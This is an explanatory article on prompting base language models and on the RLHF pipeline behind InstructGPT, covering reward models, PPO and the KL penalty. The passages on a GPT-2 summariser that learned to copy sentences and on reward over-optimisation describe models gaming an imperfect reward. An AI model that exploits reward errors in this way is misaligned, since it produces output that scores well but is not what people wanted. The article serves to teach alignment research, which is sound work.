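# How RLHF turns a pre-trained language model into an assistant, and how this changed the way models are used

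## What a pre-trained language model does and how people prompted it

A large language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Developers build one in two stages. During pre-training, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a vast collection of web pages, books and code as well as possible. During post-training, they turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of post-training. People compare replies, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write replies that the separate model scores highly. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Until about 2022, most people who worked with large language models used base models,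 and they needed some skill to get useful results.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes parts of words or single characters. An algorithm, usually byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary of tokens beforehand by merging characters that often occur together. In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) writes that this vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Barolo also explains that, until recently, models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few numbered tokens rather than as letters.

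For any sequence of tokens the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Pre-training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the document. The penalty, or loss, for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. After each batch of text the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over, nowadays, trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or usefulness either, except so far as true or useful text is easier to predict.

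To generate text, a program runs the model on the prompt (the text a user supplies), picks one token using the resulting probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called "autoregressive" because each output becomes part of the next input. The program can pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, or always take the most likely one, and a setting called temperature moves between the two. Each token constrains those after it, so a continuation that starts as a list tends to go on as a list.

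### Why a base model does not simply answer

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and nothing else. Plenty of documents contain that line, and they go on in different ways:

- "Canberra."
- "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?"
- "(a) Sydney (b) Melbourne (c) Canberra (d) Perth"
- "My daughter asked me this at breakfast and I had to look it up."

The second belongs to a worksheet, the third to a quiz, and the fourth to a blog. All are good predictions. A base model spreads its probability over them, so a random draw may produce any one, even if the model would rate Canberra far more likely than Sydney once the text had clearly reached an answer. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose web data contained many questions followed directly by more questions.

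OpenAI published a real case. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced a post-trained version of GPT-3 under the name InstructGPT, described the original as a model that users could coax into performing tasks with carefully engineered prompts. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same kind, as a sample printed by OpenAI records: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang, evolution. In the RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, a base model receives the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It completes the sentence and then runs on into web debris, including a deadline under an internet gambling law and a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. A post-trained model given the same words, in a slide by Lambert, replies that it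 was George W. Bush, adds that he served two terms, and stops. (Many recent base models do often answer a bare question.)

Users therefore learned to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the text they wanted. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, described prompting as ruling out unwanted continuations. Their example is a prompt that asks for an English translation and then gives a French sentence. The most common failure was that the model wrote another French sentence. A line break after the French helped, and quotation marks helped a bit more. The most reliable fix was a layout, such as "French:" on one line and "English:" on the next, that left the model little to write except the translation.

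The same technique can produce something like a chatbot with no further training. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) placed a dialogue prompt in front of Gopher, a DeepMind base model, and published the resulting conversations. The prompt made the output read as a dialogue but did little to make it reliable. In one conversation, Gopher answered several questions about cell biology mostly correctly and gave a working Wikipedia link. In another, it gave the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open, wrote that no country in South America speaks French (French Guiana does), and answered "No" when asked whether it had any uncertainty about its answers.

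### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

The best-known way to pin a task down was to put solved examples in the prompt. Here is one small translation task in three forms. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples:

```
Translate English to French.
bread =>
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single example:

```
Translate English to French.
apple => pomme
bread =>
```

A few-shot prompt has several:

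```
Translate English to French.
apple => pomme
house => maison
to sleep => dormir
bread =>
```

In each case the desired continuation is "pain". Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The word "learning" can mislead, because the model's parameters don't change and the examples have no effect once the prompt is gone.

The terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3. Until then, the standard method was fine-tuning, which meant training a pre-trained model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task, then starting again for the next task. Brown and colleagues tested how well a single model could perform many tasks without fine-tuning. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier non-sparse language model (sparse models use only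 part of their parameters at a time), and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its context window, the most text it could process at once, was 2,048 tokens, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. For each test question, the researchers drew examples at random from the task's training set, separated them with line breaks, and put the question at the end. On multiple-choice tests, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

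These are some of the 2020 results for the largest model:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (accuracy, %) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WebQuestions (accuracy, %) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up. With few-shot prompting, it scored higher than every fine-tuned system under the same restriction. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage, and F1 measures the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer. On both tests, the examples in the prompt add a few points to an already high score.

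The other two rows show more about what the examples contribute. On WebQuestions, which also tests factual knowledge, the score nearly triples. A few dozen question-and-answer pairs are unlikely to contain the facts needed for the test, so the model already had most of that knowledge and the zero-shot prompt failed to draw it out. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. A base model cannot tell from the passage alone that the next word must end the sentence, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples remove this ambiguity, but one example was not enough and lowered the score.

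Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy by ten points and lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty.

### How fragile the prompts were

Averages like these hid a good deal of variation. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt included four solved examples. When only the order of those examples changed, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

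They traced the swings to three biases. The first is towards whichever label is most frequent in the prompt. On a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. This bias also explains why a single example can lower accuracy. On DBPedia, a topic-labelling test, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one, because the model tended to repeat the one label it had been shown. The second bias is towards labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the first. When three Positive examples were followed by a Negative one, nearly 90% of the answers were Negative. The third is towards words common in the pre-training text. On DBPedia, whose classes are all the same size, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

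Zhao and colleagues measured the combined bias by putting "N/A" where the review should go. An unbiased model would split evenly between the labels, because the input has no content. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A". For a review scored at 60% Positive and 40% Negative, this gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. They called this contextual calibration. "Calibration" here means correcting an offset, as in zeroing a set of scales, rather than the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Such a large gain from a crude adjustment suggests that many of the wrong answers came from a shifted threshold, and that the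 model's ability to tell good reviews from bad was largely intact.

An order that worked well on one model could work badly on another, so a user couldn't just find a good order and keep it. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports results for all 24 orders of four examples on models of several sizes. An order that scored 88.7% on one version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, scored 51.6% on the next smaller version. The rank correlation of the orders between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, so an order's rank on one was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. Increasing model size reduced the effect of order, but more on some tasks than on others. At 175 billion parameters, the standard deviation was down to 0.6 points on SST-2 but was still 7.3 on Subj, where the model separates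 subjective from objective sentences.

The problem has since shrunk, but how much depends on which models and tests are compared. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters along with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Accuracy varied by about 2.0 points (again a standard deviation) when they reordered a fixed set of examples, and by about 2.3 when they swapped in different ones. That is much less than the 10.7 points by which the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 varied on SST-2 in the 2021 tests. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories that appears in both papers, the newer models average 2.7 points from order alone, while the largest GPT-3 varied by only 1.7 in 2021. As before, good orders did not carry over. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

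Layout matters too, sometimes more than the order of the examples. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates examples. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which spacing, separators and capital letters changed accuracy by as much as 76 points on some models. It also cites work in which more capable models were less sensitive to format, but still affected by it. The largest of these figures are worst cases, and a typical user would see smaller shifts. Still, a single few-shot score from this period measures the model and the prompt together, and a low score may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

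### Do examples teach a task or point to one?

Examples in a prompt may help because the model learns the task when it reads them, which is what the title of the GPT-3 paper suggests. Or the model may have learned the task during pre-training, and the examples only indicate which task the user wants. Brown and colleagues left this open, and said in a footnote that their terms were meant to cover both possibilities.

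Reynolds and McDonell argued for the second reading, which they called task location. Nobody could learn French from ten sentence pairs, so a model that translates after seeing ten pairs must have learned French during pre-training. If so, a well-phrased prompt with no examples should do about as well. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two GPT-3 models, scored in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On the larger model, a bare "French: … English:" layout with no examples scored 33.3, against 27.9 for ten examples in the original paper's style. Adding one example to the bare layout lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a story to continue. The evidence is thin. It covers one task, and on the smaller model the bare layout scored slightly below the ten examples (23.5 against 25.1). The ten-example baseline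 was also well below the 38.3 that OpenAI had reported with 64 examples. The results do establish that the published zero-shot scores understated what the model could do.

A sharper test is to put wrong labels on the examples, which should hurt a model that works out the task from them more than one that only recognises the task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels in the prompt with random ones, on 26 datasets and with models from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy generally fell by 0 to 5 points. Even prompts in which every label was wrong beat prompts with no examples, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification with such prompts. Accuracy fell further, by 3 to 16 points for most of the models, when sentences from an unrelated source replaced the example inputs. It fell by 5 to 16 points when random English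 words replaced the real labels and the model had to produce the label itself. So the examples were useful chiefly for showing what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how the two are laid out.

That is good evidence for the pointing view, but it does not rule out that a model can learn a new rule from its prompt. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model with that ability might fall back on what it learned in pre-training. The averages also hide exceptions. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the experiments and found that correct labels did matter in some settings.

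Consistently flipped labels do contain a rule. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and the reverse, a model that follows the examples will score far below 50% against the true labels, while one that ignores them will still score well. Wei, Lu and colleagues ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), with 16 examples per label. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. The base version of PaLM, a Google model of up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%, and text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM and text-davinci-002 had learned the reversed rule from the prompt and applied it even though it contradicted what their training text implied about the two words. The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn what each label meant only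 from the examples. This reduced the accuracy of small models a lot but of large models only a little. The largest models could even learn to classify by a simple numerical rule, although the examples did not match a familiar task.

The same paper also compares PaLM with Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. Its accuracy never fell below chance, as it would have if it had followed them. The extra training seems to have made the model rely more on the ordinary meanings of words.

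Later results fit the general picture but differ on how much model size matters. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight flipped examples to a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and its SST-2 accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 47.4%, close to chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples only refine what a small model already does. A more cautious reading is that eight examples disrupted the old rule but were too few to teach the new one. (The paper's headline figure, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.) *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, so the labels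 were having an effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on one group of tasks. It therefore seems doubtful that there is a fixed size below which models cannot do this, and the task and the number of examples probably matter as much as size.

The two readings may describe separate processes inside one model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and tests whether they are independent by disabling each group of heads while the labels are flipped. In most of the tests that made GPT-3 famous, the labels had their usual meanings, and the examples seem to have helped mainly by pointing the model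 to a task it already knew. A clear sentence could in principle identify the task as well as thirty examples, provided the model treated the sentence as a request.

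## The three training steps that turn it into an assistant

A base model often continues the text of an instruction instead of carrying it out. OpenAI largely corrected this in InstructGPT, its 2022 post-trained version of GPT-3, using three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people wrote good replies and the model learned to imitate them. Second, OpenAI trained a separate model, called the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. Third, it used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Strictly speaking, RLHF covers only the last two steps. Developers have since changed much of this process, but InstructGPT is still a good example of how the steps fit together because OpenAI published its data sizes, formulas and settings.

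### From simulated robots to written instructions

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. A reward for winning a game is easy to define, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead learned the reward from human choices, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

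The first large test on a language model used GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 human judgements, labellers (the people paid to judge the outputs) preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86 to 88% of comparisons. Training it to summarise went less well. After 60,000 judgements, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They were told to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions did not mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copied sentences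 as a quick test of accuracy. The model had learned to produce summaries the labellers chose, but these were not what the researchers wanted.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put much more effort into the labelling. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers, which was on 77% of pairs. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the labellers' judgements beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate such summaries. OpenAI then used almost the same method to train InstructGPT to handle whatever its customers asked for.

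### Imitating demonstrations

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The contractors' work went into two of the three datasets:

| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
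| SFT | 12,725 | contractors 11,295, customers 1,430 | a reply to imitate |
| Reward model | 33,207 | contractors 6,623, customers 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | customers | nothing |

Customers typed their prompts into a web page for trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, which displayed a notice that OpenAI might train on what they entered. Almost half of the prompts in the reward-model set asked for a piece of writing, such as a story. Open questions made up 12% and brainstorming 11%. About 96% of the data was in English. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had to start the collection itself, and its contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts. The 12,725 SFT prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different sets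 of solved examples.

SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but on demonstrations. For each one, training raises the probability of every token in the contractor's reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. OpenAI trained on the whole set 16 times. The model was overfitting after the first pass, judging by the loss on demonstrations kept back for testing, meaning it had begun to memorise its training examples at the expense of predicting new ones. Yet further passes kept improving both its reward-model scores and its human ratings, so the loss on reference replies is evidently a poor guide to how useful people find the model's own replies.

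Stiennon and colleagues had given reasons for training the model beyond imitation. The next-token loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate bad demonstrations along with good ones. And imitation requires people who can write the answer, while comparison only requires people who can recognise the better of two answers.

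### The reward model and its loss

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and reply instead of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Training was less stable with a 175-billion-parameter reward model, and the last step would have needed far more compute.

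For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI dropped ties and trained the reward model on the remaining pairs. For one prompt, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the contractor ranked higher (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one ranked lower (the loser). The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives reply $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score gap of any size into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all pairs in the ranking, and the fraction in front divides it by the number of pairs so that a prompt with nine replies doesn't count six times as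 much as a prompt with four. Training lowers the average of this loss over all prompts.

Suppose the winner scores 2 and the loser scores 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose the winner 73% of the time. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. Equal scores would give a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69, and swapped scores would give 27% and 1.31. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, with the largest changes for pairs where the prediction was furthest off.

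The idea that a difference in scores determines the probability of a choice comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only differences matter, adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any of the probabilities, so OpenAI had to set the zero point itself, by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. A large difference means that people choose the same reply nearly every time, but that reply may be only slightly better. Correcting an obvious typo can produce a larger difference than an improvement in substance that half the labellers overlook.

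Pairs from the same ranking have many replies in common. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, each reply appeared in as many as eight separate updates, so the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same update solved the problem. It also reduced computation, because the model then had to process each reply only once.

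### Whose preferences these are

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about which reply was better 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from 72.4% of the time. To check whether it had only learned those people's habits, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained on four, leaving out a different group each time. The model correctly predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

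A drop of under three points suggests that most of what the reward model learned was common to the contractors. The accuracy itself is harder to judge. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice will often be wrong about an individual. Its best possible accuracy is between about 73%, if labellers split evenly on some pairs and all agree on the rest, and 84%, if every pair is equally disputed. The reward model could therefore have been anywhere from close to this limit to more than ten points below it. OpenAI's data can't show which, because it saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons.

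All five groups had also passed the same selection, which required candidates to agree with the researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, with a soft threshold of 75%. Of the nineteen contractors who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The researchers also shaped the results by writing the instructions and ruling on doubtful cases. The customers who supplied the prompts influenced the results too, and most of them had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the method as fitting the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, and make no claim about human values in general.

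OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers used to judge the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In each round of the last step, called an episode, the program draws a customer's prompt at random, the language model writes a complete reply, and the reward model scores it. InstructGPT's training ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times, with a new reply each time. The main practical difference from SFT is that the model now learns from its own text, including its mistakes, and nobody supplies a correct answer.

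A single score for a reply of a hundred tokens gives no indication of which tokens deserve the credit. The usual way of handling this was an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had published in 2017. As Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does RLHF Scale?*, such training involves up to four models at once: the language model in training, the reward model, a frozen reference model (for the KL penalty described below) and a value model. The value model estimates, from the prompt and the reply so far, what score the finished reply will get. One cycle of InstructGPT's training went like this:

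1. The language model writes replies to 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each reply.
3. The program compares the outcome with the value model's estimates. If a reply scores 1.5 where the estimate was 1.0, its tokens did better than expected. The size of the surprise is the "advantage".
4. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The value model is corrected as well.

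Because the scores and estimates are noisy, a big step based on a few hundred replies could easily damage the model. PPO limits the step by maximising, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the reply was written. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, the objective rewards increases up to 0.12 and nothing beyond. In the next cycle the model writes new replies, and the limit starts afresh from the new probabilities.

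Many small steps can still add up to a long way. For this reason the objective also contains a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting point. The full objective for InstructGPT is

$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim \text{pretrain}}\big[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\big]$$

Each $E$ is an average, the first over customers' prompts $x$ and the model's own replies $y$. $\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole reply, and $\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen SFT model gives to it. If the model in training has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to write the reply, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 the reply loses 0.046 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the model's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL)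 divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty is meant to discourage the model from giving one kind of answer to everything and to keep its replies similar to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

The last term applies the pre-training objective to documents from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it, with a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on some standard tests.

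These steps took far less computation than pre-training. OpenAI reports that pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Contractors preferred the resulting replies to GPT-3's by a wide margin.

### What the KL penalty steers towards

If we leave out the pre-training term and imagine that training could run to perfection, the best possible model has a simple formula. Take one prompt, and write $\pi_{ref}$ for the reference model and $r(y)$ for the reward of reply $y$. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

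$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right]$$

The reward can be written as $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which brings both parts under one logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The expression in the denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all replies, and divide by it:

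$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model's probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

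Here is the result for a prompt with only three possible replies:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

At $\beta = 1$ the three weights are $0.70 \times e^0 = 0.70$, $0.25 \times e^1 = 0.68$ and $0.05 \times e^3 = 1.00$. Dividing each by their sum, 2.38, gives the third row. Always giving reply C would yield a reward of 3, but its KL divergence from the reference is also 3.00 (the logarithm of 1/0.05), so the penalty would cancel the reward. Staying with the reference model would yield an average reward of 0.40 with no penalty. The optimum has an average reward of 1.55 and a penalty of 0.68, which leaves 0.87. Halving $\beta$ halves the penalty for any given divergence, and reply C then gets most of the probability.

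A reply that has a probability of zero under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward, since the formula only multiplies. Language models hardly ever give a reply a probability of exactly zero. In practice, though, a reply that never turns up in 256,000 samples never receives a score, and training can reach it only by way of similar replies that do turn up. The reference here is the SFT model, not the base model. InstructGPT used a version that had gone through the demonstrations twice, with 10% pre-training text mixed in. SFT may already have made some of the base model's replies much more likely and others much rarer before any reward came into play, and the formula does not cover those changes. (Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, measured the penalty for their summariser from the pre-trained model itself.)

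Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, in which the reference model is the prior, the rewards are the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this reading, the procedure makes sense only with the penalty. Without it, the best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply to each prompt. This would happen even with a flawless reward model, since any probability given to the second-best reply lowers the average reward. They point out that methods other than reinforcement learning also work well for approaching a target distribution, and conclude that approaching the target explains the success of RLHF better than maximising reward does.

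How well this describes real training depends on how close training comes to the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the distance for a small GPT-2 with a known reward function, estimating the optimum by reweighting many samples. A significant gap remained after two million episodes, though longer training mostly closed it. InstructGPT's training used about an eighth as many episodes and a very weak KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's weight by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Such a large factor is plausible because a particular reply of a hundred tokens can easily have a probability of $10^{-30}$. But it places the optimum very far from the SFT model, and InstructGPT's training probably stopped well short of it. Korbak and colleagues note that their account is little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also does not explain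 the observed pattern that reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Optimising an imperfect reward model

The formula multiplies the probability of any reply that scores highly, even if the score is wrong. Suppose the reward model gave reply C in the table a 3 by mistake, because C has a feature that labellers usually like but that doesn't help here. The SFT model would write C 5% of the time, but after ideal training at $\beta = 0.5$, the model would write it nearly 90% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the over-scored reply has a probability of 2% and is the worst of three. The reward model still ranks the two common replies correctly, so a test on ordinary samples would rarely reveal the error.

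Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stops improving and then falls. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training a series of summarising models against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asking labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

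Collecting enough human judgements to map the whole curve would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. They chose InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score along the way. They did this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training and keeps whichever of the model's $n$ replies has the highest proxy score.

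In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two short formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad R_{RL}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both have different values in the two formulas. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

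Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so more optimisation was possible before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times did not. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy's errors any faster. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak quality at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one started out better and gained less.

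For a given KL divergence, training with the KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than training without it, but the gold score was no better. The penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far training moves the model but doesn't improve the gold score at a given distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading requires both an explicit penalty and training that has converged, but takes these results as a hint that the difference between an explicit penalty and early stopping may matter little in practice.

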